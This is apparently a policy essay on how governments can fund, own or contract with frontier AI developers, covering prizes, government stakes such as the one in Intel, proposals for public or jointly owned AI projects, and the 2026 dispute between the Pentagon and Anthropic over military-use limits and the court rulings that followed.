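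Prizes suit test tools because one good tool can serve every agency and the testers can keep changing the hidden cases. The planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge did not reveal the trouble with C, which suggests adding real cases wherever possible. Few real cases of hidden behaviour in AI models have been confirmed, so an agency could hold back part of the prize for a year while other researchers try to defeat the tool.

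Prizes and promises to buy are poorly suited to a goal such as "make a model that is safe". Nobody has a test that covers everything a capable model might do, and a large reward would encourage companies to exploit the gaps in any test. Grants or joint research suit this goal better, because the work includes finding out what to measure.

Even a good test can reward a product that nobody wants. For inventions that are still far off, Kremer and colleagues suggest making the countries that use a vaccine pay a small part of its price, because they will not pay for one that meets the specification but does not suit them. An AI agency could copy this by adding $4 to every dollar that a laboratory chooses to spend on an approved tool. The company would then earn nothing from a tool that passed the test but that no laboratory bought. Laboratories would also be less likely to take tools they did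 not want, as they might if the tools were free.

### Why a large developer may ignore a prize

A $3 million prize could pay ten good engineers for a year, and winning it may bring a small security company new customers, but neither the money nor the customers would matter much to Anthropic.

Under the sizing rule, even a larger prize may not be enough for a company with better uses for its resources. In the earlier example of what a company gives up, every dollar of resources could have brought in $2.50 of revenue, so $300 million of research costs the company $750 million. At a 30 percent chance of success, it needs a prize of $2.5 billion rather than $1 billion. A smaller company with the same chance and no better use for its engineers would enter for $1 billion, and the government would have no reason to pay more.

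A famous company also has more to lose from failing in public. Few people notice if a start-up comes fourth, but customers may remember that a market leader lost to a university team. This may be part of why Naver and Kakao stayed out of Korea's second-chance round. Naver Cloud also had less to gain, because it owned enough chips to supply them to the project. Even a company short of computing power must be offered a large amount to have a reason to enter. The chips each Korean team received are worth about half a day of Anthropic's computing bill in early 2026.

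The conditions can put off a large developer too. A frontier developer would be reluctant to enter a contest that required it to publish its best model, because the model is its product, whereas a security company can publish its entry and sell its expertise afterwards.

A government that needs the developer's own researchers would therefore do better to promise, as with Pfizer, to buy a product that the company could also sell to others. Secure data centres or tools for controlling AI agents might qualify. If the government needs only the model's capabilities, it can ask the developer for credits and let smaller teams compete to build on the model.

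## Investing in companies or building jointly owned projects

Frontier developers can't ignore their owners as easily as they can ignore a prize. A government that owns part of a company shares in its profits for as long as it keeps its stake, and may also get a say in what the company does. How much say it gets depends more on the rights that come with the stake than on the stake's size.

### What an owner can decide

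With a passive stake, the government benefits from any dividends or rise in the share price, but it agrees not to use its shares to influence the company. It has no right to choose research projects, test unreleased models or borrow engineers.

Voting shares may give a government little influence. Anthropic's founders control just over half the votes in their company, so a government with 5 percent could lose every vote it cared about. A veto is more useful to a small owner. In 2025, the US government obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel when it approved the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets the government block certain decisions, such as moving production abroad, although it owns no ordinary stock in the company. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* points out that companies could design many such structures, including some that let minority shareholders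 veto particular policy changes.

A veto in an AI company might cover a foreign takeover or the publication of a dangerous model's weights. But it can only block decisions, so it can't make good researchers spend a year on a problem the company would rather ignore. An owner with most of the votes could replace the directors and change the research plan, though the researchers could then leave.

Governments can also invest through a venture fund. The CIA set up the best-known example, In-Q-Tel, as an independent nonprofit in 1999. In-Q-Tel buys small stakes in start-ups, usually alongside private investors, and often pays the company to adapt its product for intelligence agencies. It was an early investor in Palantir, and in 2003 it invested in Keyhole, a mapping company that Google bought the following year and turned into Google Earth.

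In-Q-Tel probably influences companies' research more through the work it pays them to do than through the shares it buys, because the work gives their engineers a specific problem to solve. This arrangement suits a start-up that needs a few million dollars and a first customer. A frontier developer needs neither, so this kind of fund is more useful for reaching smaller companies that make secure hardware or testing tools.

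In a jointly owned project, the partners share ownership of the laboratory, the computers or the finished model, and can agree on the research plan before they hire anyone. This gives a government the most influence over research. It is also much more ambitious than sharing a supercomputer, where a company can still train whatever it likes in its share of the machine's time.

### The government's stake in Intel

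In August 2025, the US government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, which had lost nearly $19 billion the year before. The price was about $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares, or $20.47 each, which was below the market price. Intel described the stake as passive, with no board seat or other governance or information rights.

The government had already set aside the money for Intel. According to Manufacturing Dive, $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon.

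The government agreed to vote with Intel's board on matters that need shareholders' approval, GovCon Wire reported. It also received a five-year warrant, which gives it the right to buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent. If Intel sold the foundry while Intel shares were worth much more than $20, the government could buy new shares far below their market price, at the other shareholders' expense. The warrant therefore discourages a sale without requiring the government to win a shareholder vote.

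In return, the government dropped profit-sharing and clawback conditions on grants it had already paid to Intel, according to Notebookcheck. The deal gave taxpayers part of the company's value but reduced the government's leverage over how Intel used public money. That could be a bad trade for an agency that cares mainly about research.

Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400 percent by July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). That would make the government's stake worth more than $40 billion, though chip stocks in general also rose. In an earlier rescue, during the financial crisis, the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for a stake of about 60 percent and lost roughly $10 billion, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

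The Intel stake may not be passive in practice. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign. Michigan Public's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says* (2025) quotes the president's account of their meeting: "He walked in wanting to keep his job". A president who can put that much pressure on a company can influence it without voting shares, even if the government has promised to be a passive shareholder.

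Intel is now one of more than a dozen companies in which the administration has taken direct stakes, according to American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds*. It acquired the stakes by using the CHIPS Act and the Defense Production Act and by converting government loans into shares.

### The 2026 proposals for stakes in AI developers

OpenAI's Sam Altman first suggested a government stake to the administration in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. That February, the president ordered a plan for a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give citizens a share of the growth from AI.

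The idea got much more attention in June, when Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies. Days later, on 5 June, President Trump told reporters that public stakes could become "a partnership with the American public", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). He and OpenAI favoured a much smaller version in which companies would donate shares voluntarily, and people in the industry expected donations of 1 to 5 percent, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026).

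Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill on 18 June that would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Companies with other large businesses would have to separate them from their AI work, so that the public received shares in the AI business. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

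The bill would also give a seven-member commission control of the fund's votes, which it would use to block company decisions it considered harmful and push for better ones. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues that a fund this large could regularly sell shares to raise money and still keep its influence. The commission could probably redirect research far more than any minority shareholder could. But Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

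On 2 July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth $42.6 billion. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary and that OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes. The plan would probably need an act of Congress, because the CHIPS Act covers chipmakers and not AI developers.

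The timing made people suspicious, because OpenAI was still waiting for the White House to let it release GPT-5.6 widely. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to gain favour with the administration. Speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* also said that Altman might want government contracts. These are guesses about motives, and Altman had been suggesting such an arrangement for more than a year before the GPT-5.6 review.

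Anthropic has not made a similar offer. It and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The company wants the public to share in the gains by other means. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that, if unemployment reaches 5 percent, the government should let more people hold investment accounts and allow more kinds of asset in them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Fortune (2026). For much higher unemployment, Anthropic lists sovereign wealth funds among the ideas it wants to research but does not endorse them, according to Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?*

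OpenAI and the White House do not appear to have announced any agreement since July, although private talks may have continued. Anthropic's stock market listing in November has made it much simpler for a public fund to take a small stake in the company, because the fund can now buy shares like any other investor. It would get the ordinary rights of a small shareholder, and Anthropic would not owe it special access to its models or staff.

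### Sharing the gains without weakening the regulator

The case for public ownership is strongest if AI companies become enormously valuable while many people lose their jobs. A public fund would then give everyone some of the gains, including people who could never afford to invest. Ownership might also give officials more reason to protect a company from theft or approve its power supply quickly, because the government would share in the profits. A government can also wait ten years for a return, while private investors might press the company to sell something sooner.

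An investor's patience matters most to a company that is short of money, as Intel was. It matters much less to Anthropic. A donated stake provides no capital, and OpenAI would be giving away $42.6 billion of its owners' wealth, about 150 times the $280 million gap that kept a company out of the research project in the earlier example. The government would get a valuable asset but no claim on the company's researchers' time. If it wanted help with AI safety or nuclear security, it would do better to ask for that directly.

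The main objection is that the government would own part of a company it is supposed to regulate. If a safety rule cut the value of a trillion-dollar company by 2 percent, or $20 billion, a government that owned 5 percent would lose $1 billion by adopting it, and one that owned half, as under the Sanders bill, would lose $10 billion.

A sensible government would still adopt a rule that prevented much larger harms. But the $1 billion loss would show up in the share price within minutes, while nobody would see the accident the rule prevented. That would give an official who already doubted the rule another reason to delay it. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) makes the broader point that a stake gives the government a financial incentive to help these companies grow.

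The government already has a version of this conflict because it taxes companies' profits. If the $20 billion fall reflects lower future profits, the government also loses about $5 billion in future tax revenue at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent. The 5 percent stake makes its total loss about a fifth larger.

A government stake does more damage when it covers only one company. Suppose the government holds a $50 billion stake in one company and officials delay a competitor's model. If the company gains enough customers to raise its value by 2 percent, the government's shares gain $1 billion. Taxes don't create a similar reason to favour one company, because the competitor would have paid tax on its profits too. David Sherman of the cloud network io.net told Axios that a stake would give one company "a government stamp of approval". Rivals could reasonably wonder whether their safety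 reviews were fair.

Equal stakes in every large developer, as OpenAI suggested, would remove much of the favouritism among those companies. But the fund holding the stakes would still lose money if a newcomer took their customers. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by making the fund independent, giving it no votes, and forbidding its managers to discuss the companies with regulators. Norway's sovereign wealth fund avoids most of the conflict by investing only abroad, but an American fund could not do that if its purpose was to share the profits of American AI.

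Those protections would also remove nearly all the fund's influence over research. A government would struggle to keep its shares out of politics while also using them to steer a company. If it mainly wants money, a tax is simpler and would apply to every company, including new ones, without making the government a partner in any of them.

### Belfield's plan for a project with allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the most detailed proposal for a jointly owned project. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, suggests that the United States, its democratic allies and leading companies should train the most advanced models together. The allies could include Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The companies could include the large AI developers, Nvidia, the firms that make its chips and the firms that make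 the chipmaking machines.

People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield prefers a comparison with the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States led and several allies helped pay for, with Lockheed Martin as the main contractor. The F-35 partners shared sensitive technology and had to protect it in ways that physicists at CERN do not. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

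His plan has five phases:

1. The governments agree on a pilot, choose companies and a site, and commit money. Because other buyers have already ordered the current generation of AI chips, the project promises to buy the next one.
2. The partners build a computing cluster, probably in the United States, and train a frontier model. They assess its risks before, during and after training. Users in the participating countries get access through a central service, or licensed organisations receive the weights.
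3. If the pilot succeeds, the partners decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster and a more capable model.
4. Other frontier projects join. Chipmakers sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps only to the project. Companies outside can still train smaller models or build on the project's.
5. The partners agree with rivals such as China on ways to monitor the project, so that those countries have less reason to fear a secret military programme. The rivals do not join.

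Companies would join partly because of the cost. Belfield thought the largest clusters could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so a company that built one alone would be risking its future. Governments would share the expense and secure land, permits and energy. They would also protect the cluster from foreign spies, which companies are unlikely to do well enough on their own because strict security slows research and drives away staff. The companies could still profit from the models.

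Before the fourth phase, a company can weigh joining the project against carrying on alone. In the fourth phase, the project gets first claim on the best chips, so a company that carries on alone falls behind. It may then join because refusing has become so unattractive. That would satisfy the participation condition, but joining would no longer be very voluntary.

Belfield compares his plan with leaving the work to private companies and with a project run by one government. He ranks the options from 1 (best) to 3 on seven qualities.

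| Quality | Private companies | One government | United States, allies and companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept it as fair | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tests models properly before use | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for those in charge to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Likely to be possible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

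These rankings are his judgments, which he presents as a contribution to a debate that is far from settled. Several of them rest on the idea that partners in a joint project have to justify their decisions to one another. An American president could start a secret training run in a national project, but would find it much harder to hide one from a dozen partners who were funding the project. The partners would also want to see evidence before agreeing to a large risk.

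How well a jointly owned project works depends on whether the partners can say no. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting its partners, who could withdraw if they disagreed. The Netherlands and Taiwan would have much more leverage than a country that contributed only money, because the project could not get its chips without them.

He prefers a partnership to a purely state-run project mainly because the companies already have the staff, chips and experience. Buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, seizing them would bring years of lawsuits, and the US government has had little practice running anything similar for decades. Excluding the companies would also turn them into opponents of the project.

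The plan assumes that more computing power will keep producing better models, and so training costs will keep rising. Belfield put the cost of training a frontier model in 2024 at $10 million to $100 million and expected it to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. The computing cluster typically costs about ten times as much as the training run. He says the case for the plan would be much weaker if better algorithms made training cheap, or if companies could spread training across many small data centres.

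Spending has risen at least as fast as Belfield expected, but private investors have so far been willing to pay. A developer that can raise as much as Anthropic has little need for allied governments' money, though it may still want their electricity, permits or protection against spies. The politics have also become harder, since the US government has not even made clear whether its allies may test unreleased American models. Belfield's plan would look more attractive to companies if investors lost patience, and to governments after a serious theft or accident.

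### Publicly owned AI and nationalisation

In September 2024, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a group at Vanderbilt University, argued that the US government should build and own AI technology outright, from chips and data centres to finished applications. According to Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, the public system would complement private ones, and the government would regulate private AI companies somewhat like utilities. Part of the group's argument is that a government with its own AI experts could judge companies' products more accurately and would be less likely to overpay for bad ones.

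The group also expected public staff to be cheaper and motivated by the mission. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a set of notes on the proposal, Lockwood considers this nonsense because nobody with the necessary skills is affordable by ordinary standards. He is probably right about the few hundred people who know how to train the best models. But Britain's AI Security Institute has hired testers who can break the safeguards of every model they examine, so a government can attract some excellent people for work that companies do not offer.

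A government could pursue a more modest version of public AI by keeping a team that adapts open models for secret or unprofitable work and checks what companies tell it, without trying to match OpenAI's latest model. The team could also judge the results of milestone agreements and prizes. A full public competitor would cost far more, and a slow budget process could leave it permanently a generation behind.

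Nationalisation would instead give the government existing companies, with their models and, at first, their staff. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders propose this if private investors stop supporting the two companies. They point out that the founders of both companies promised to develop AI for humanity's benefit and then gave in to commercial pressure. They believe public owners could align the models with democratic values instead of profits, and note that the United States has developed space and telecommunications technology for the public good before.

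Altman said in early 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

The government would pay less for shares if it waited for a crash, but it might also have to take over the companies' bills. Unless a bankruptcy court cancelled Anthropic's computing contracts, taxpayers would owe hundreds of billions of dollars for a business that investors had just stopped supporting. So far, investors have been eager to buy Anthropic's shares.

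*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the free-market R Street Institute, argues that nationalisation would replace many competing experiments with reviews and licences. It adds that some of today's leading companies were almost unknown a few years ago, and that officials who control an industry tend to protect the companies already in it. Researchers could also leave, especially if the government replaced their shares with a civil service salary and required a security clearance. The government would then own the company's computers and weights but lack the people who would have built the next model.

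Supporters can reply that the market is already concentrated in a handful of companies whose leaders nobody elected. That criticism is fair, but it better supports regulating those companies than merging them under one owner. Belfield acknowledges the danger of concentration in his own plan, which might reduce about four frontier projects to one, and he wants strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

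Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms for military use because the Pentagon did not own the company. Under public ownership, the same disagreement would have been between officials and their own employees. People who trust elected governments more than technology executives may prefer public ownership, but they would also have to trust every future government with the company's models.

A government would probably nationalise an AI company gradually rather than seize it outright. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalisation usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies and companies' dependence on government contracts. Each step can look reasonable on its own. A government that takes a small stake but does not want to end up running the company should therefore say at the start when it will sell its shares and what it will never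 use them to demand.

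## Deciding who controls use and what happens in a dispute

A government can put pressure on a company as its customer and regulator, even without owning part of it. The company also has some power over any agency that relies on its model. Either side could use its power to force better terms after they have made a deal, which is called hold-up. Fear of hold-up can stop a partnership from starting, even if neither side would ever have done it.

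### How each side can become trapped

Suppose an agency spends $20 million connecting a company's model to its systems and expects the model to be worth $60 million more than the agreed fees, for a net gain of $40 million. Once the work is done, switching to an equally good model would cost $50 million, so the company could raise its fees by almost that much without losing the agency as a customer. The agency would then lose nearly $10 million on the project, so an official who thinks this is likely will turn the project down, even though it would be worthwhile at the agreed fees.

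The company can become trapped too, as in the earlier example of a chip that only the government wants. If the company spends $100 million on a version of its model that works only on classified networks and costs $20 million to run, the agency could later cut the fees to just over $20 million. The company would still do better by continuing than by ending the partnership.

A signed contract prevents much of this because neither side can change the price on its own. It gives less protection when it comes up for renewal or when the work changes in a way nobody foresaw, and almost none when the government uses powers unrelated to the contract.

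Those powers can put far more at risk than the company invested. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk in 2026, the company feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" of that year's revenue. Its defence award was worth at most $200 million over two years, which would earn it at most $20 million at a 10 percent margin. Even a 1 percent chance of losing $3 billion has a higher expected cost, $30 million.

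### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Its usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

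In autumn 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent the winter exchanging draft terms with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. The Pentagon eventually offered terms that included some of Anthropic's language. But Anthropic thought these terms would still let officials set the limits aside when they considered it necessary, according to a person familiar with the talks cited in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026).

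Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

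The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

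On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The consequences spread beyond military work. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had built the nuclear-risk classifier with Anthropic, sent the company stop-work orders. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. An agency that wants a company's help with nuclear safety therefore has an interest in how the rest of the government treats that company.

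### What each side argued

The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a supplier that might decide, during a war, which lawful orders its product would carry out. In a four-page memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and wrote that the company wanted an "approval role" in military decisions. He later said that, at a December meeting, Anthropic had told the Pentagon it would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of the company's bans.

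Michael's other example was an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked the episode to Palantir and the January capture of Venezuela's president, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

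Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control. It also argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon's work to another supplier. Anthropic also told the court that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it.

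The Pentagon's concern about reliability is more serious than its fear of a hidden switch, which the government largely stopped relying on in the California court. A commander who has planned an operation around a model needs to know beforehand what it will refuse to do, and a company that trains a model to refuse some requests may not be able to predict every refusal. But this is true of every developer's models. It is a reason to test a model carefully or buy a different one, not to make a company that sells software to the military stop using Claude in its other work.

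### Two courts reach opposite results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the laws behind the two designations require challenges to be filed in different courts. Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its main claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the second designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

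| Question | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Could Anthropic change Claude's behaviour? | Not after delivery, and the Pentagon tests each new model first | Yes, by training each new version |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
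| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it should have had one beforehand | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands |

The different wording of the two laws explains part of the split. The D.C. Circuit majority decided that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, so Anthropic's good intentions did not matter. Both courts also considered why the Pentagon had acted, and the judges disagreed about the facts. Lin gave weight to Hegseth's public accusation of "arrogance" and to two years in which the same restrictions had caused no security concern. The D.C. Circuit majority pointed out that the Pentagon acted after Anthropic refused its terms.

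The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor openly enforcing its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, takes a similar view in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Its members have an interest in limiting the government's power over suppliers.

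On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In November, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a prediction on. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote, and the September ruling remained in force.

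For now, defence contractors may not use Claude on Pentagon contracts. Some may stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to do so, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If they did, it would have some of the same effect as Hegseth's wider ban, which the government admitted in the California case had no basis in law.

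Other parts of the government have continued to work with Anthropic. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency, itself part of the Pentagon, started using Mythos in April. Lin cited this as evidence that the government did not really fear sabotage. It also shows how hard it is for a government to give up a model that does something better than any other.

### The terms other developers accepted

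Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer. OpenAI has published an extract from its contract, but several of the protections it emphasises are known mainly from the company's own descriptions.

| Term | Anthropic before the dispute | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Uses allowed by the company's policy | "All lawful purposes", according to the contract extract |
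| Autonomous weapons | Banned | Banned where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, according to the contract extract |
| Safeguards | Partly trained into the model; the company could not alter a delivered model | OpenAI says it keeps control of them |
| Company staff | Anthropic had clearance to support classified projects | OpenAI says its cleared staff work with government personnel |
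| Where the model runs | On partners' platforms | OpenAI says only in the cloud, not on local devices |

OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons mostly repeats what the government already requires of itself. Bloomberg Government's report on the deal noted that Altman's promise of "human responsibility for the use of force" was close to long-standing Pentagon policy and stopped short of Anthropic's ban. OpenAI also said its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, and later added contract language against deliberately using its system to spy on Americans.

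OpenAI relies more on technical control. Running a model only in the cloud makes it easier to monitor and update, and keeps it off weapons that have to work without a connection. This may protect against misuse better than a written ban if the company cannot check compliance with the ban. But a cloud model can still help choose targets, and classified work may limit what even staff with security clearances can see or report.

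Much less is public about the terms Google and xAI accepted. Both agreed to work on classified networks, and Hegseth's January order requires the "any lawful use" clause in all AI contracts, so both have probably accepted it. It is unclear whether they also have cleared staff, control over safeguards or a cloud-only rule.

OpenAI appears to have kept more technical control over its model than Anthropic had and, like Anthropic, it trains its models to refuse some requests, so the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to it too. Accepting the Pentagon's clause has helped OpenAI avoid trouble so far, but the ruling leaves it vulnerable if it and the Pentagon later disagree about what the clause means.

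*Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by two law professors, attributes the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI partly to how they are organised. A trust with a safety mission can appoint most of Anthropic's board. OpenAI's nonprofit parent can use the company's profits for charity, so OpenAI can defend a controversial contract as a source of money for good causes. This explanation is plausible, but with only two companies to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of their structures from the effect of their leaders' views.

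### Export controls, the Defense Production Act and "voluntary"

The Commerce Department, like the Pentagon, came into conflict with Anthropic, and in June 2026 it placed export controls on two of the company's models. Export controls generally require a company to get a licence before supplying a product abroad, and sometimes before giving foreign nationals in the United States access to it. They could hurt a developer with many foreign customers and employees more than losing a defence contract would.

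The episode was short. Anthropic was close to a deal to restore access to its Fable model by the end of June and had overcome the dispute by 30 June, according to *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026). In early September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signalled that relations had improved, according to *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (Reuters, 2026). The controls may have had a sound security purpose, but a company that can lose foreign customers this quickly has a strong reason to agree to officials' later requests.

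The Defense Production Act, a law from 1950, lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other work. Hegseth threatened to use it but does not appear to have done so. The law could plausibly require a developer to serve the Pentagon before other customers. It is much less certain that it could force a company to retrain a model, or to sell it for uses the company doesn't offer to anyone. Lin also thought the threat undermined the Pentagon's case for excluding the company as a danger to national security, because it implied that the company was essential to national security.

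These measures change what happens to a company that refuses a partnership. The participation condition assumes that such a company can carry on with its ordinary business. In the earlier example, the government research project left the company $280 million worse off, so it would decline. If refusing brought a 10 percent chance of a $5 billion loss, the expected cost of refusing would be $500 million, and the company would accept even though the project itself was no more attractive than before.

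The word "voluntary" should therefore mean that a company can refuse and lose only the partnership itself. A government can buy from a competitor instead without coercing the company, but threatening the company's private customers or export licences is coercion, even if the agreement is called voluntary. In May 2026, *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford, 2026) described the administration as using federal contracts for influence while it expanded voluntary testing. Companies that negotiate with the same government over both contracts and testing are unlikely to treat them as separate.

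So far, the pressure has not kept the largest companies away, since the Pentagon expanded its classified work with eight companies two months after the designation. They may have considered Anthropic a special case, or they may have been afraid to refuse. The count also leaves out companies that never approached the government. Fear may be a poor basis for research too, because an official can often tell whether a company has signed an agreement but not whether it has assigned its best people.

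### Should the government or the supplier set the limits?

Many people who dislike how the Pentagon treated Anthropic still agree with the Pentagon's main principle, that the government should decide how the military lawfully uses AI. Voters can remove a government but not the chief executive of an AI company. If every supplier could add its own rules, the military might have to fight under different rules for each product. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

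The opposing argument is that an elected government's right to decide what the military does doesn't include a right to make a particular company help. A company that refuses to build an autonomous weapon doesn't stop the government from building one with someone else. Limiting use to lawful purposes is also a weaker restriction than it sounds, because the executive branch's lawyers often decide what is lawful, sometimes in secret, and Congress wrote many of the relevant laws before this technology existed.

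Both arguments have merit, and the right answer probably depends on why the supplier wants the limit. If Anthropic thinks Claude cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, the limit is like an engine maker's warning about a maximum temperature. The two sides can test the claim and agree to lift the limit if the model passes. If the company thinks a use is wrong even when the model works perfectly, no test will settle the disagreement. The company should then say so before signing, and the government should be free to choose another supplier but should not punish the company for refusing.

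Congress would be the best source of permanent limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A law would bind every supplier, including any replacement, whereas Anthropic's bans did not bind the companies that replaced it. But Congress may take years to act, and a contract can set limits in the meantime. The more an agency depends on one supplier, the stronger its case for keeping the supplier's limits few and precise.

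### Terms that could contain a dispute

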